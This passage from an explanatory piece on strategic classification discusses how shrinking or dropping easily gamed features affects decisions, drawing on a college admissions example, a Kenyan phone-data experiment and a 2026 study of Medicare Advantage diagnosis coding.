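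Reducing the weight on a feature also has no effect when the decision-maker uses one score and a cut-off, since halving both the weight and the cut-off leaves every decision unchanged, but it matters when there are several features. In the earlier example of a college that combines a test with grades, weights of 0.6 on the test and 0.4 on grades gave A a reach of 0.2 and B a reach of 0.1. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, A's reach falls to 0.1, while B's falls only to 0.0875 because its members now work on their grades. The groups are then almost level, although the college is using the test less than it might if nobody gamed it.

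Björkegren and colleagues used this approach in their Kenyan experiment, where their method gave less weight to phone habits that people could change easily. If every habit were equally easy to change, the method would shrink all the weights much like ridge regression, a standard technique that penalises large weights.

*Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) shows that dropping the features that are easiest to game altogether is generally a mistake if ease of gaming is the only criterion. Its main case is Medicare Advantage, a US programme that pays private insurers more for sicker patients, which gives insurers a reason to record more diagnoses. In 2024 the government removed some diagnoses from the payment formula, including angina and a form of malnutrition, partly because of this incentive.

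Kaur and colleagues find that a feature that is easy to game can be worth keeping if it predicts well and the other features are about as easy to game. Dropping it makes more sense when a less manipulable feature carries similar information. The decision-maker should choose which features to keep and how far to shrink their weights together, because each choice affects the other. In tests on healthcare payment data with simulated gaming, their method reduced the damage from gaming while keeping much of the accuracy of a formula that uses every feature. But they studied a single decision-maker's errors, and a feature that is hard to game on average may still be much easier for one group to game than for another.
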